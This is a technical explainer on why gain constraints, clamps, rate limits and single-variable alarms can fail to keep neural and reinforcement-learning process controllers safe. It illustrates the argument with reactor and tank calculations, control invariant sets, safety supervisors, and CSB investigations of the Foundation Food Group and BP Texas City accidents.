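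The penalty's main weakness is that it acts only at the points the program tries. Ten inputs with ten values each give 10 billion combinations, far more than any training run can visit. Turner and Guiver made this objection. Under the patent, typically 10 to 20 percent of the training points may also violate a constraint's bounds to any degree before the program treats that constraint as broken. Hartman and colleagues defend this as a way to stop a few outliers from distorting the model, but a controller may spend hours at one of those outliers. Process Engineering's *Easy as APC* describes a later Pavilion product that added external hard limits on the sign and value of each gain as a failsafe.

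Turner and Guiver's alternative, the bounded derivative network, makes the limits part of the formula. For one input, a simplified version is:

$$y = w_0 + a x + \sum_j c_j \log\cosh(v_j x + b_j)$$

The slope of log cosh is tanh, so the gain is

$$\frac{dy}{dx} = a + \sum_j c_j v_j \tanh(v_j x + b_j)$$

Since tanh always lies between −1 and +1, the gain always stays between a − S and a + S, where S is the sum of the absolute values |c<sub>j</sub>v<sub>j</sub>|. If a = −2 and S = 1.5, the gain is between −3.5 and −0.5 for every input, even far from any data. To keep the gain within limits, it is therefore enough to limit a and S during training. Far outside the data, each tanh approaches −1 or +1, so the model approaches a straight line with a permitted gain.

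This rules out gain inversion and zero gain for each pair of variables, provided the engineer knows the true sign. Some processes have no single sign. Warming a reactor can raise the yield up to some temperature and lower it beyond that, so a model forced to have a positive gain would be wrong above that temperature. Separate bounds rule out correlated gains only if they are tight enough, for example if they force each valve to affect its own zone more strongly than the other zone by a clear margin. In the two-zone example, bounds of −3.5 and −0.5 would allow all four learned gains.

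The 2003 paper also calls the design a universal approximator, meaning that it can fit any reasonable function, but the Aspen Technology patent says it is "not a universal approximator". The patent's description makes more sense for a constrained model, because a model that can only slope downward cannot fit a curve that rises.

### Gain sign in recent work

Later research is still divided between penalties and built-in constraints. *Physics-Constrained Taylor Neural Networks* (2024) tested both, and reports better predictions than unconstrained networks gave on data from a building's heating and ventilation system and from TCLab, a small temperature-control kit. A constrained model also worked in a predictive controller for a nonlinear process with several inputs and outputs.

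*Data-Driven Prediction and Control of Hammerstein-Wiener Systems with Implicit Gaussian Processes* (2025) takes the first approach, using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of possible curves. The method adds artificial data points that favour a positive slope, much as Hartman did with his random inputs. According to the paper, this cannot guarantee a rising curve.

Other designs guarantee the sign through the network's structure. *Modeling and Control of Deep Sign-Definite Dynamics* (2025) applies such constraints to models of a two-tank system and a hybrid vehicle powertrain, and reports more accurate predictions and smoother commands than existing methods. For electricity grids, *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) constrains the controller itself, relating its network's weights so that a larger control signal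 always gives a larger command. An equivalent policy for a cooling valve could never respond to a rise in reactor temperature by closing the valve.

For several valves, the most relevant design is a network described in the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025). The network is monotone and also bi-Lipschitz, which means that the change in its output has both an upper and a lower bound for a given change in the inputs. If the network has as many outputs as inputs, the lower bound also applies to combined moves. If an engineer set this bound at 0.5 K per percent in the two-zone example, the learned matrix would violate it, because it predicts a change of only 0.2 K when the valves move in opposite directions. The survey's example is a power network, so the design's benefit for a chemical reactor remains to be shown.

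All of these methods need someone to supply the correct sign. They stop a network from learning a false sign from the records, but they will also enforce a sign that an engineer got wrong.

### Policies that go straight from measurement to command

A policy network has no separate process model whose gains an engineer could limit, but it can still respond in the wrong direction, especially early in training. In *Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)*, Braniff and Tian (2025) counted how often this led to overheating in a simulated reactor based on a real incident. Above 480 K, a second reaction that releases a lot of heat becomes significant and can cause a runaway. The policy controls the temperature by adjusting the cooling system's heat transfer coefficient.

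Braniff and Tian compared two versions of DDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The ordinary version starts with random weights and adds random noise to its commands to find out what works. The YANN version starts from a conventional predictive controller. To build it, they solved the control problem in advance for a linear model of the reactor, which gave a separate linear rule for each of seven regions of operation, and built a network that reproduces these rules exactly. They then added trainable layers that output zero at first, so the network behaves like the conventional controller when training begins and needs no random noise.

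Each run had 50 training episodes, and an episode ended with a large penalty if the reactor temperature passed 480 K. Ordinary DDPG was run twice, once from a lucky random start and once from an unlucky one.

| Run | Times above 480 K in training | Average test cost before training | Average test cost after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, good start | 1 | 800 | 664 |
| DDPG, poor start | 9 | Over 30,000 | 604 |
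| YANN-DDPG | 0 | 94 | 92 |

The poor start eventually gave a slightly better policy than the good one, and Braniff and Tian suggest that its many violations may have helped it learn. On a real reactor, those violations would have been nine overheating events. None of the three trained policies incurred the overheating penalty in the ten final test episodes. The counts therefore reflect the risk of training on a live plant more than the risk of running a finished policy, and three runs give only a rough estimate even of the training risk. The counts also include every crossing of 480 K, whether or not a check would have caught the command that caused it.

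Much of the YANN version's advantage came from the linear model. Braniff and Tian derived it from the reactor's own equations, so it correctly predicts that more heat transfer lowers the temperature. They note that engineers without such equations would fit the linear model to data. If the data came from a reactor already under control, the fitted model could have the wrong sign for this effect, and so could the starting policy built from it.

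Even a policy with the right sign depends on its measurements. The normal operating temperature in this study is about 475 K, only 5 K below the limit. Braniff and Tian did not test faulty sensors, but if the thermometer read a steady 6 K low, a policy that held the reading at 475 K would hold the reactor at 481 K, above the limit. A PID loop on the same thermometer would have the same error, and detecting the bias requires a second source of information about the temperature.

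## Why limits on a command's size and speed do not keep a plant safe

Clamps and rate limits rest on the assumption that a plant that receives only normal commands will stay in a normal state. This is true of some processes. If water flows steadily through a stirred tank with an electric heater, each heater power leads to its own final temperature. Engineers call such a process self-regulating. They can work out the temperatures at the lowest and highest permitted power, confirm that both are safe, and set the clamp accordingly.

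The assumption fails if the plant doesn't settle when the command is constant. In some equipment, the effect of a small command error keeps accumulating. In other equipment, a small disturbance grows on its own, even if the command was correct when the disturbance arrived.

### A tank that slowly fills

Suppose a tank with a cross-section of 10 m² receives 100 m³ of liquid an hour, and a neural controller sets the flow of the pump that empties it. The clamp allows 5 percent either side of the normal flow, so any outflow from 95 to 105 m³/h passes. The network commands 98 m³/h, which is 2 percent too low. The level h then rises at

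$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \frac{F_{\text{in}} - F_{\text{out}}}{A} = \frac{100 - 98}{10} = 0.2 \text{ m per hour}$$

With 1 m of free height above the normal level, the tank overflows after five hours. The command changed once, by 2 m³/h, and then stayed constant, so a rate limit would not block it.

A tighter clamp only delays the overflow. With a clamp of 0.5 percent, the worst low command fills the same metre in 20 hours. The tighter clamp also stops the controller from matching larger changes in feed. If the feed rises to 103 m³/h, the clamp limits the pump to 100.5 m³/h, and the level rises by 0.25 m an hour.

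How long the error lasts matters more here than how large it is. A network that was 2 percent low for an hour and 2 percent high for the next would move the level up 0.2 m and back down. An average error measured on test data can't distinguish this harmless pattern from a dangerous error that stays in one direction. A controller that responds to the measured level will correct its own mistake, so the tank overflows only if something prevents the response, such as a stuck level sensor or a network that has learned a gain near zero between pump flow and level.

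### A reactor that leaves its operating point on its own

Accumulation at least gives people hours to notice. A standard textbook reactor is much faster. The teaching notebook *Simulation of an Exothermic CSTR* uses it (CSTR stands for continuous stirred-tank reactor), and so do two studies of learned control described below. Feed flows into a 100-litre vessel at 100 L/min, carrying 1 mol/L of a reactant at 350 K. As in the cooled tank described earlier, a jacket with coolant at temperature T<sub>c</sub> removes the heat of reaction. The reactant concentration c and the temperature T follow

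$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \frac{q}{V}(c_f - c) - k\,c \qquad\qquad k = k_0\,e^{-E/RT}$$

$$V\rho c_p\,\frac{dT}{dt} = (-\Delta H)\,V k c + q\,\rho c_p\,(T_f - T) - UA\,(T - T_c)$$

The constants are k<sub>0</sub> = 7.2 × 10<sup>10</sup> per minute, E/R = 8,750 K, a heat of reaction ΔH of −50 kJ/mol, a heat capacity ρc<sub>p</sub> of 239 J per litre per kelvin, and UA = 50 kJ per minute per kelvin. The normal coolant temperature is 300 K.

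With these numbers, the reactor can rest at 350 K. At that temperature k is 1.0 per minute, so half the reactant is used up and c is 0.5 mol/L. The reaction alone would heat the vessel by 104.6 K a minute, and the coolant, 50 K colder than the contents, cools it at the same rate. The feed arrives at 350 K, so it neither heats nor cools the contents.

If the contents warm by 1 K, the reaction speeds up by about 7 percent, which adds 7.5 K a minute of heating before the concentration has time to change. The jacket and the slightly cooler feed remove only 3.1 K a minute more. The reactor therefore gets hotter, which speeds up the reaction again. The faster reaction also uses up reactant, which slows the growth somewhat. To find the net effect, engineers linearise the equations by replacing each curve with its tangent at the resting point. The linearised system has a growth rate of 2.83 per minute,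 so a small excess doubles about every 15 seconds.

At the linear rate, an excess of 0.5 K therefore grows past 10 K in about a minute. In the full equations, it grows a little faster because the reaction rate curves upward. It passes 5 K after roughly 40 seconds and 10 K after roughly 50. The coolant command stays at 300 K throughout, the middle of its permitted range of 285 to 315 K.

A reactor that starts 0.5 K too cold drifts the other way. With coolant at 300 K, the heat balance is also satisfied near 324 K and 370 K. At 324 K the reaction uses only about an eighth of the reactant. LearnChemE's *Multiple Steady States in a CSTR*, an interactive simulation of a similar reactor, shows the same pattern. Whenever the balance curves cross at three points, the middle steady state is unstable.

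Other plants are unstable too. The standard reactor model that Hicks and Ray introduced, for example, has one growing mode at its operating point, as *Nonlinear Controller Design with Prediction Horizon Time Reduction Applied to Unstable CSTR* (2021) reports. Stein (2003), in *Respect the unstable*, a lecture on the limits of feedback control, argued that most dangerous uses of automatic control involve unstable plants that diverge too fast for a person to control by hand. He linked inadequate control systems for such plants to deaths. When deviations double every 15 seconds, a controller has to keep making correct small adjustments, so a constant command is a failure even if its value is ordinary.

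### How large a deviation the coolant can correct

A clamp also limits how much help a good controller can give. The coolant can fall at most 15 K below its normal 300 K, and each kelvin cools the contents by 2.09 K a minute, so the strongest correction is about 31 K a minute. The linearised growth adds 2.83 K a minute for every kelvin of excess. The two are equal when the excess is

$$\frac{2.09 \times 15}{2.83} \approx 11 \text{ K}$$

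Beyond 11 K, according to the linear estimate, the reactor heats faster than the coldest permitted coolant can cool it. The same reasoning applies to any unstable plant. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves that if a simple one-variable system is unstable and its command has a maximum size, no controller can bring it back from every starting point at an exponential rate.

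The true margin is smaller than 11 K, because the linear estimate leaves out the upward curve of the reaction rate. In the full equations, with the concentration at 0.5 mol/L and the coolant dropping immediately to 285 K, a reactor that starts 6.5 K too hot warms a little further and then cools back down. One that starts 7 K too hot climbs to about 367 K. It then cools because the reaction has used up most of the reactant, but by that point it would have passed a temperature limit of 355 or 360 K.

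Adding a rate limit shrinks the margin further. Suppose the coolant temperature may change by only 5 K a minute, so that it needs three minutes to reach 285 K. For a rate limit r that takes much longer than the growth time to reach the clamp, the largest recoverable excess in the linear model is approximately

$$\frac{2.09\, r}{2.83^2} \approx 1.3 \text{ K} \quad \text{for } r = 5 \text{ K per minute}$$

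The margin has dropped from 11 K to 1.3 K. With a rate limit of 10 K a minute, it is about 2.6 K. *Antiwindup and Override Control for Exponentially Unstable Systems with Actuator Constraints* (Glattfelder and Schaufelberger, 2005) covers plants of this kind, with limits on both the actuator's position and speed, and describes the recoverable region as "very limited". A rate limit is meant to slow down a network that suddenly asks for much warmer coolant, and it does. But on an unstable plant it slows the recovery just as much, so an engineer who tightens it after a scare may be making the reactor less safe.

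### Control invariant sets

Since a command's size and speed can't tell an engineer whether the plant is safe, the useful question is whether the plant can still be saved from where it is. The control invariant set, the states from which the controller can keep the plant within its limits indefinitely, answers that question. The formal definition looks only one step ahead. Bo, Yin and Liu (2023), in *Control invariant set enhanced reinforcement learning for process control*, write it as follows, with X for the states within the safety limits and U for the permitted commands:

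$$R \subseteq X \text{ is control invariant if, for every } x_k \in R, \text{ there is a } u_k \in U \text{ with } x_{k+1} \in R$$

The largest such set is the maximum control invariant set.

If the storage tank has a steady feed of 100 m³/h and an outflow adjustable between 95 and 105 m³/h, every level between the tank's limits belongs to the set, because the controller can hold the level by setting the outflow to 100 m³/h. If the feed rises to 110 m³/h and stays there, the set is empty. The pump can remove at most 105 m³/h, so the tank overflows from any starting level unless someone cuts the feed.

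For the reactor, the set has two dimensions, temperature and concentration. Bo and colleagues set the temperature limits at 345 and 355 K and computed the maximum set numerically. It covers the whole temperature range but only a band of concentrations, because concentration affects how fast the reactor heats or cools. According to the equations, a reactor at 350 K with the coldest coolant cools by 31 K a minute if it holds 0.5 mol/L of reactant, but heats by 31 K a minute if it holds 0.8 mol/L. In the second case it passes 355 K in about ten seconds, whatever the controller does.

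Bo and colleagues write that the state of a reactor outside the maximum set "will eventually diverge". That is slightly too strong for this reactor, which cools down once it runs short of reactant when it starts 7 K too hot. The definition implies only that such a reactor can't avoid crossing a limit, which is still unsafe.

### Restricting a learned policy to the set

Bo and colleagues used the set to train a reinforcement-learning policy that chooses the coolant temperature every six seconds. They made three changes to ordinary training. Every training episode starts inside the set, so the policy doesn't train on reactors that can't be saved. The reward is 10,000 for each step that ends inside the set and −1,000 for each step that ends outside. After a step outside, the simulator returns the reactor to its previous state and the policy chooses again.

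Twenty policies were each trained this way on 10,000 episodes, then tested on 10,000 more episodes of 200 steps, starting from random states in the set. On average they left the set in 8.42 percent of test episodes, ranging from 0.02 percent for the best policy to 13.90 percent for the worst. Policies trained in the ordinary way, with rewards tied to the temperature and concentration limits instead of the set, left it in 34.30 percent of episodes. With five times as much training, the rates fell to 4.84 percent for the first group and 14.58 percent for the second.

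The control problem already included the coolant limits of 285 to 315 K, so a clamp doesn't prevent these failures. The failure rates don't describe normal operation, because many of the random starting states lie near the edge of the set, where a single poor command is enough to cause a failure. A plant running steadily would rarely visit such states.

To remove the remaining failures, Bo and colleagues placed what they call a safety supervisor between the policy and the reactor:

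1. The policy proposes a coolant temperature.
2. A model of the reactor predicts the state six seconds later.
3. If the predicted state is inside the set, the supervisor sends the command.
4. If it is outside, the policy trains on this failure and proposes again, up to a fixed number of times.
5. If the policy still has no acceptable command, the supervisor takes one from a backup table of commands known to be safe for each state.

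The check depends on the predicted state, so it can reject a coolant temperature in one reactor and accept the same temperature in another. The backup table has to be good, because the guarantee depends on it when retraining runs out of time. One of the policies failed in 7.91 percent of episodes without the supervisor but stayed inside the set for all 10,000 episodes with it. Retraining also cut that policy's failure rate without the supervisor to 0.02 percent.

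The guarantee assumes that the supervisor's model is correct. In this first study, the model and the simulated reactor used the same equations, so every prediction was exact. A journal version, *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning* (Bo, Agyeman and colleagues, 2023), added random disturbances of up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K. The set must then be smaller, because it may contain only states that remain safe under every disturbance up to that size. The supervisor also has to search for the worst disturbance before it accepts a command.

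| Policy and supervisor | Disturbances | Episodes that left the set |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the set, no supervisor | None | 34.30% |
| Trained with the set, no supervisor | None | 8.42% |
| Trained with the set, supervisor | None | 0 |
| Trained with the smaller set, supervisor ignores disturbances | Up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K | 0.28% |
| Trained with the smaller set, supervisor tests the worst disturbance | Up to 0.1 mol/L and 2 K | 0 |

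The 0.28 percent consists of 28 episodes in which the model predicted a safe state but the reactor ended up in an unsafe one. The worst-case search took 0.2 seconds on a desktop computer, well within the six-second interval. The protection still covers only disturbances inside the assumed bounds. A model with a wrong gain would make errors of a different kind. A later section covers checks that predict at run time.

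In the journal version, Bo and colleagues also calculated that the most profitable resting point inside the set is at 354.98 K, only 0.02 K below the upper limit. The coolant temperature required there is 298.68 K, which is an ordinary command. Policies trained for profit settled far from this point, apparently because the penalty for leaving the set made the edge too risky. Softening that penalty to gain output moves the reactor closer to the edge, where ordinary commands are most dangerous.

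Neither study limits how fast the coolant temperature may change, so a command can jump from 315 to 285 K in one step, which few jackets can follow. With a realistic limit, the previous coolant temperature becomes part of the state, and the set gets smaller.

### Bounding the network's error before it runs

The supervisor checks each command as it comes. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) does the checking in advance. It starts from a predictive controller that already respects the plant's limits but is slow to solve its optimisation problem, and trains a small network to copy it. The question is how far the network can deviate from the original controller before that controller's safety guarantee stops applying.

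One approach is to fix the permitted error first and design the predictive controller to tolerate it. If the network's command differs from the predictive controller's by at most ε, the plant behaves as if the predictive controller were running with a small disturbance on its valve. The predictive controller therefore plans with tighter limits. It leaves a margin of ε at each end of the command range and margins on the plant's states that widen with each prediction step, because an early error has time to grow.

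The network then has to be shown to stay within ε everywhere, including at states it never saw in training. This part relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. Suppose the network matches the original to within ε<sub>D</sub> at every training point, and the nearest training point to the present state is a distance d away. In moving that distance, the original's command can change by at most L<sub>MPC</sub>d and the network's by at most L<sub>NN</sub>d, so

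$$\text{error} \le (L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}})\,d + \varepsilon_D$$

To keep the error below ε, it is enough to have a training point within a distance

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon - \varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}} + L_{\text{NN}}}$$

of every state the plant can reach.

The test case is a simulated stirred reactor with four concentrations as its state and the feed concentration of one reactant as the command. The command can range from 1.00 to 1.50 mol/L, and Alsmeier and colleagues set ε to a tenth of that range, 0.05 mol/L. With ε<sub>D</sub> = 0.01, L<sub>MPC</sub> = 3.15 and L<sub>NN</sub> = 3.5, δ is 0.006 mol/L. Covering the region with points that close together required solving the original controller's problem 6,417,883 times. During training, the program adjusted the network's weights to keep its Lipschitz constant below 3.5.

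Alsmeier and colleagues then ran both controllers for 160 steps from each of 100 new starting states, some of them near the edge of the safe region. Across all 16,000 evaluations, the largest difference between the network and the original was 0.00086 mol/L, nearly 60 times smaller than the permitted 0.05 mol/L. No run left the safe region or broke a limit. The network was also about 35 times faster, taking an average of 0.59 milliseconds per command compared with 20.73 for the original.

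The certificate isn't quite a proof for this reactor. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L<sub>MPC</sub> by nudging the state at 10,000 points and measuring how much the command changed, so the true value is larger if the command changes more steeply somewhere between those points. The theorem also requires the nearby training point to lie in the same smooth region of the original controller's law, which can bend sharply where a limit starts to bind. Alsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that closely spaced training points alone don't ensure this. The observed error is far below the permitted error, which is reassuring on both counts, but this evidence comes from simulation.

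The certificate also compares the network with the predictive controller, not with the plant. If the controller's model has a gain with the wrong sign, a network that copies the controller to within the certified 0.05 will reproduce its wrong commands. The design allows for unmodelled disturbances of 0.001, which is far too small to cover such an error.

The reactor in this test has a constant temperature, so it has no thermal runaway. Even so, Alsmeier and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 0.05 mol/L at each end of the permitted range for each concentration near the end of the planning period. Together, the two margins use up a quarter of the 0.4 mol/L range. In a second example, a drone that moves only up and down, the margins took 31 percent of the altitude range and 37 percent of the velocity range. The method would be much harder to use on the exothermic reactor, where a deviation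 grows 17-fold in a minute, so margins of this kind would soon fill the whole ten-kelvin band. Alsmeier and colleagues note that an additional feedback controller could slow the growth of the margins, but they did not build one.

### What builders of cooling and distillation controllers claim

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a learned controller that ran live in two commercial buildings with Trane Technologies, a building-equipment company. The controller, also described in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, recommends setpoints for the existing controllers to follow. According to the 2022 paper, the limits on its actions "can be met with certainty" because the software never recommends an action outside them. But later sensor readings also depend on the weather and other things the controller can't set, so it may be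 impossible to guarantee that they always stay within their limits.

The controller therefore predicts whether each sensor will stay within its limit over a stated period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when no available action looks safe, the controller hands control back to the building's conventional sequence of operations. This fallback is sensible in an office building, where the conventional sequence has run the chillers for years and a mistake usually means a warm afternoon. It works only if the conventional controller takes over while it can still recover, which on the exothermic reactor could mean within half a minute.

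Data centres are better known for learned cooling, but the public evidence is weaker than that reputation suggests. The same survey does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, because it requires a public primary source that rules out ordinary predictive control. An older survey, *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019), describes a large commercial data centre where a predictive controller set fan speeds and water flows. Its model was linear, not neural, and was learned from random experiments kept within safe bounds. *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior* (2023) says that safety concerns hinder the use of reinforcement-learning policies in real data centres, since a bad policy can overheat equipment and interrupt critical services. It proposes keeping a learned policy within its cooling constraints at every moment, using a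 proven rule-based policy as the reference.

Published neural controllers for distillation are further from a real plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020), a primer for beginners, trains one to set the reflux (liquid sent back down) and boil-up (vapour sent back up) of a high-purity column. For simplicity, the column model is linear around one steady state, so the results apply near that state. According to the primer, the column's gain also depends strongly on the direction in which the two flows change together, as it does in the two-zone reactor in the previous section. A pair of small changes in the sensitive direction can therefore upset the column more than a pair of large changes in the other, and separate clamps on reflux and boil-up do not account for direction.

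*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) defines limits on commands and limits on the plant's state differently. A limit on commands is a set from which the policy must choose, and the set can change with the plant's current state. A limit on the plant's state is a requirement on probability, such as that the temperature stay in range at least 99.9 percent of the time. The survey notes that a distillation column may have hundreds of state variables, and it recommends combining reinforcement learning with established control theory to get performance guarantees at that scale. Bo and colleagues computed their set for only two variables. Alsmeier and colleagues needed 6.4 million training points for four, and by their formula the number grows exponentially with the number of variables.

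## Why high and low alarms miss the error or sound too late

A high or low alarm checks the plant, unlike a clamp or a rate limit, so it may expose a command that looks normal but has a bad effect. But it gives no useful warning if the measurements are dangerous only in combination, if the process changes faster than the operator can respond, or if the alarm's sensor is wrong.

### Normal readings in a dangerous combination

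Suppose the cooled tank has one alarm on its feed flow and another on its cooling-water flow. Each sounds when the flow is more than two standard deviations from its average. More feed produces more heat, so the cooling water normally rises with the feed. The two flows have a correlation of 0.9 in the plant's records. Now suppose the feed is 1.9 standard deviations above average and the cooling water is 1.9 below. Neither alarm sounds, even though the tank is receiving more reactant than usual with less cooling.

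Hotelling's T² statistic measures how unusual the two readings are together. In general it is

$$T^2 = (y-\tau)^{\mathsf T} S^{-1} (y-\tau)$$

where y is the list of measurements, τ their normal values and S their covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and how they vary together. For two measurements, expressed as numbers of standard deviations z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub> from normal, with correlation ρ, this becomes

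$$T^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2} = \frac{3.61 + 6.50 + 3.61}{0.19} \approx 72$$

If the readings follow a normal distribution, 99 percent of pairs from normal operation give a T² below 9.2. If both flows were 1.9 standard deviations high, T² would be only 3.8, because the flows usually rise together.

*Statistical Process Control of Multivariate Processes* (MacGregor and Kourti, 1995) illustrates the problem with a product that has two quality measurements with a correlation of −0.94. Every batch is within the limits on each measurement's own chart, but a customer complains about one batch. When the two measurements are plotted against each other, that batch is clearly outside the ellipse that contains 99 percent of normal production. MacGregor and Kourti call charts of single measurements misleading and note that industry used almost nothing else. The same arithmetic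 applies to flows and temperatures.

A plant with hundreds of measurements needs a further step, because many of them move almost in unison and S becomes impossible to invert reliably. Principal component analysis replaces the measurements with a few combinations that account for most of the variation. For the two flows, the main combination is "both rise together", which carries 95 percent of the variation. T² is then calculated from the main combinations only, and a second statistic, the squared prediction error, covers the rest:

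$$\text{SPE} = \sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2$$

Here ŷ<sub>i</sub> is the value of measurement i that the main combinations predict. The mismatched flows give a T² of zero on the main combination, because one is as far above normal as the other is below it. Their squared prediction error is 7.2, against a 99 percent limit of about 0.66. MacGregor and Kourti recommend using both charts, because T² detects an unusually large movement of a familiar kind and the squared prediction error detects a relationship that the records don't contain.

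Neither chart reliably detects a drift along the normal correlation. If both flows climb to 2.4 standard deviations above average, T² is about 6.1 and the squared prediction error is zero, so neither joint chart signals a fault. The single alarms do sound, which is a reason to keep them. At 1.9 standard deviations no alarm sounds, although the cooling valve may be almost fully open, with little cooling left. MacGregor and Kourti also describe charts that add up small deviations over time and detect a small lasting shift sooner. These would catch the drift, but they would also sound whenever the plant deliberately raised production.

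The joint charts also become less reliable when a neural controller takes over, because part of the normal correlation comes from the old controller, which raised the cooling water whenever the feed rose. A new controller that cools the tank in a different but safe way will trigger the charts. If engineers then rebuild the charts from the new controller's records, any recurring error in those records will count as normal.

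A 99 percent limit also produces false alarms. About one normal reading in a hundred exceeds it, so a chart with one independent reading a minute gives about 14 false alarms a day. Each alarm signals that something is unusual, but the operator has to do further work to find which variable is responsible.

### An alarm after the last chance to act

An alarm signals a state that the plant has already reached. Whether that is early enough depends on the process safety time, which is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if the safety function does nothing. *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), takes this definition from the standard IEC 61508-2.

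Only part of that time is available for a response. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) separates the time the process takes to reach the trip point from the time left after it. The distinction confuses practitioners. On Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), a member of the committee for the related standard IEC 61511 said that the definition only partly helps in deciding how fast equipment must respond. The committee was adding a new term, maximum equipment response time.

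The unstable reactor from the previous section has a very short process safety time. Suppose its controller freezes with the coolant at 300 K when the contents are 0.5 K above their resting temperature of 350 K. The vessel must stay below 370 K, and the high alarm sounds at 365 K. The table gives a numerical solution of the reactor's equations. The last column assumes that an operator drops the coolant to its minimum of 285 K at that moment and the jacket responds instantly.

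| Time after the freeze | Temperature | Result of dropping the coolant to 285 K |
|---|---|---|
| 37 s | 355 K | The reactor starts to cool at once |
| 47 s | 360 K | The temperature peaks at about 369 K |
| 52 s | 365 K, alarm sounds | The temperature peaks at about 420 K |
| 55 s | 370 K | The reactor is already at its limit |

The alarm sounds about five seconds after the last moment when the coolant could have kept the reactor below 370 K. By then the contents are heating at 84 K a minute, and the coldest permitted coolant reduces this only to 52 K a minute. The process safety time is 55 seconds, and three of them remain when the alarm sounds.

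Lowering the alarm threshold helps, but not enough. An alarm at 355 K leaves about ten seconds to act, too little time for a person to notice it, work out the cause and change the coolant. An alarm at 351 K leaves about 37 seconds, but ordinary fluctuations would keep setting it off. A process this fast therefore needs an automatic response.

Alarms work much better for slow processes. The storage tank in the previous section takes five hours to overflow. An alarm halfway up the free height leaves two and a half hours, enough for an operator to walk to the tank and look inside.

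Even with enough time, the operator may not respond correctly. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, counts the operator's action as part of the alarm function. An alarm function in the guidance's low-integrity class reduces risk by a factor of 10 at most, so it fails at least one time in ten.

### A false reading that reaches both controller and alarm

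The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated two fatal accidents that show how alarms fail when sensors fail. Neither involved a neural controller, but a neural controller would depend on the same kinds of instrument.

On 28 January 2021, liquid nitrogen overflowed from a freezer at the Foundation Food Group poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia. The nitrogen evaporated and displaced the air in the room, and six workers suffocated. According to CSB's *Fatal Liquid Nitrogen Release at Foundation Food Group* (2023), a single bubbler tube measured the liquid level. Gas flows steadily through the tube into the liquid, and the pressure it needs indicates the depth. Both the level controller and the high-level interlock, which was supposed to shut off the nitrogen, relied on this measurement.

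The tube was bent during maintenance, leaving its tip above the height at which the freezer overflows. Investigators could not establish how this happened. When they later filled the freezer with water to test the controls, it overflowed while the control system measured no liquid and commanded maximum flow throughout. With a straight tube, both the controller and the interlock worked as designed. The freezer's log contained no high-level event from the day of the accident.

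The controller's command would have been correct for a nearly empty freezer. It was within the valve's range, so a clamp would have passed it. The interlock gave no protection because it received the same false level reading.

An earlier hazard analysis had listed bubbler failure as a possible cause of overflow, with the high-level alarm as a safeguard, but that alarm also relied on the bubbler. The CSB wrote that the designer had "incorrectly identified the bubbler tube as a safeguard for itself". The analysis had grouped several causes together, which made the mistake easy to overlook, because the alarm would have worked if a control valve had failed instead. The manufacturer has since fitted two independent tubes and a temperature sensor that detects liquid nitrogen at the freezer's inlet.

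At BP's refinery in Texas City, several level instruments failed in different ways. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower pumped liquid into it for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The tower overfilled, and the liquid escaped and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. CSB's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) compares the level the operators saw with the true level, which investigators calculated afterwards. The tower was 52 m tall, but its level transmitter covered only a 1.5 m span near the bottom.

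| Time | Transmitter reading | Height this indicated | Calculated true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The level reading fell as the tower filled. Gurung, Jayadeep and colleagues explain in *Texas City Refinery explosion* (2020) that the transmitter was a displacer, which senses buoyancy, and that nobody had calibrated it for the liquid's density. Once a displacer is fully submerged, adding liquid no longer raises the reading, but heating the liquid lowers it, because warm liquid is less dense and gives less buoyancy. The operator expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, so the false trend looked right.

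The tower had two high-level alarms. One used the transmitter and sounded at 3:09 a.m., when the reading reached 72 percent. It stayed on until the explosion ten hours later. Operators routinely filled the tower above that point during start-up, so they expected this alarm and did not treat it as a warning. The other alarm used a switch independent of the transmitter and should have sounded at 2.4 m, but the switch had failed. The CSB found that its silence reinforced the operator's belief that the level had dropped. The operators did not know what height should trigger it, so they had little reason to suspect a fault.

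Comparing the flows into and out of the tower could have exposed the problem. At 10:10 a.m. the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day entering and 4,100 leaving. The outflow reading was false, because the outlet valve was shut. Even so, the two readings implied that about 105 m³ an hour was accumulating in a tower that holds 586 m³. The control system displayed the flows on separate screens and did not calculate the balance.

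Texas City is weaker evidence about controllers than about alarms, because a person closed the outlet valve. The start-up procedure called for automatic control at 50 percent, and a working automatic loop that received a reading of 97 percent would have opened the valve. The false reading would have misled a controller in other circumstances, for example if the controller had responded to the falling trend.

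### A fault that the controller hides

An alarm can also miss a fault when the sensor is accurate, because the controller keeps the reading normal. MacGregor and Kourti point out that feedback control moves variation from important variables, such as temperature, to the manipulated variables. A fault can therefore grow for weeks while the controlled variable stays at its setpoint.

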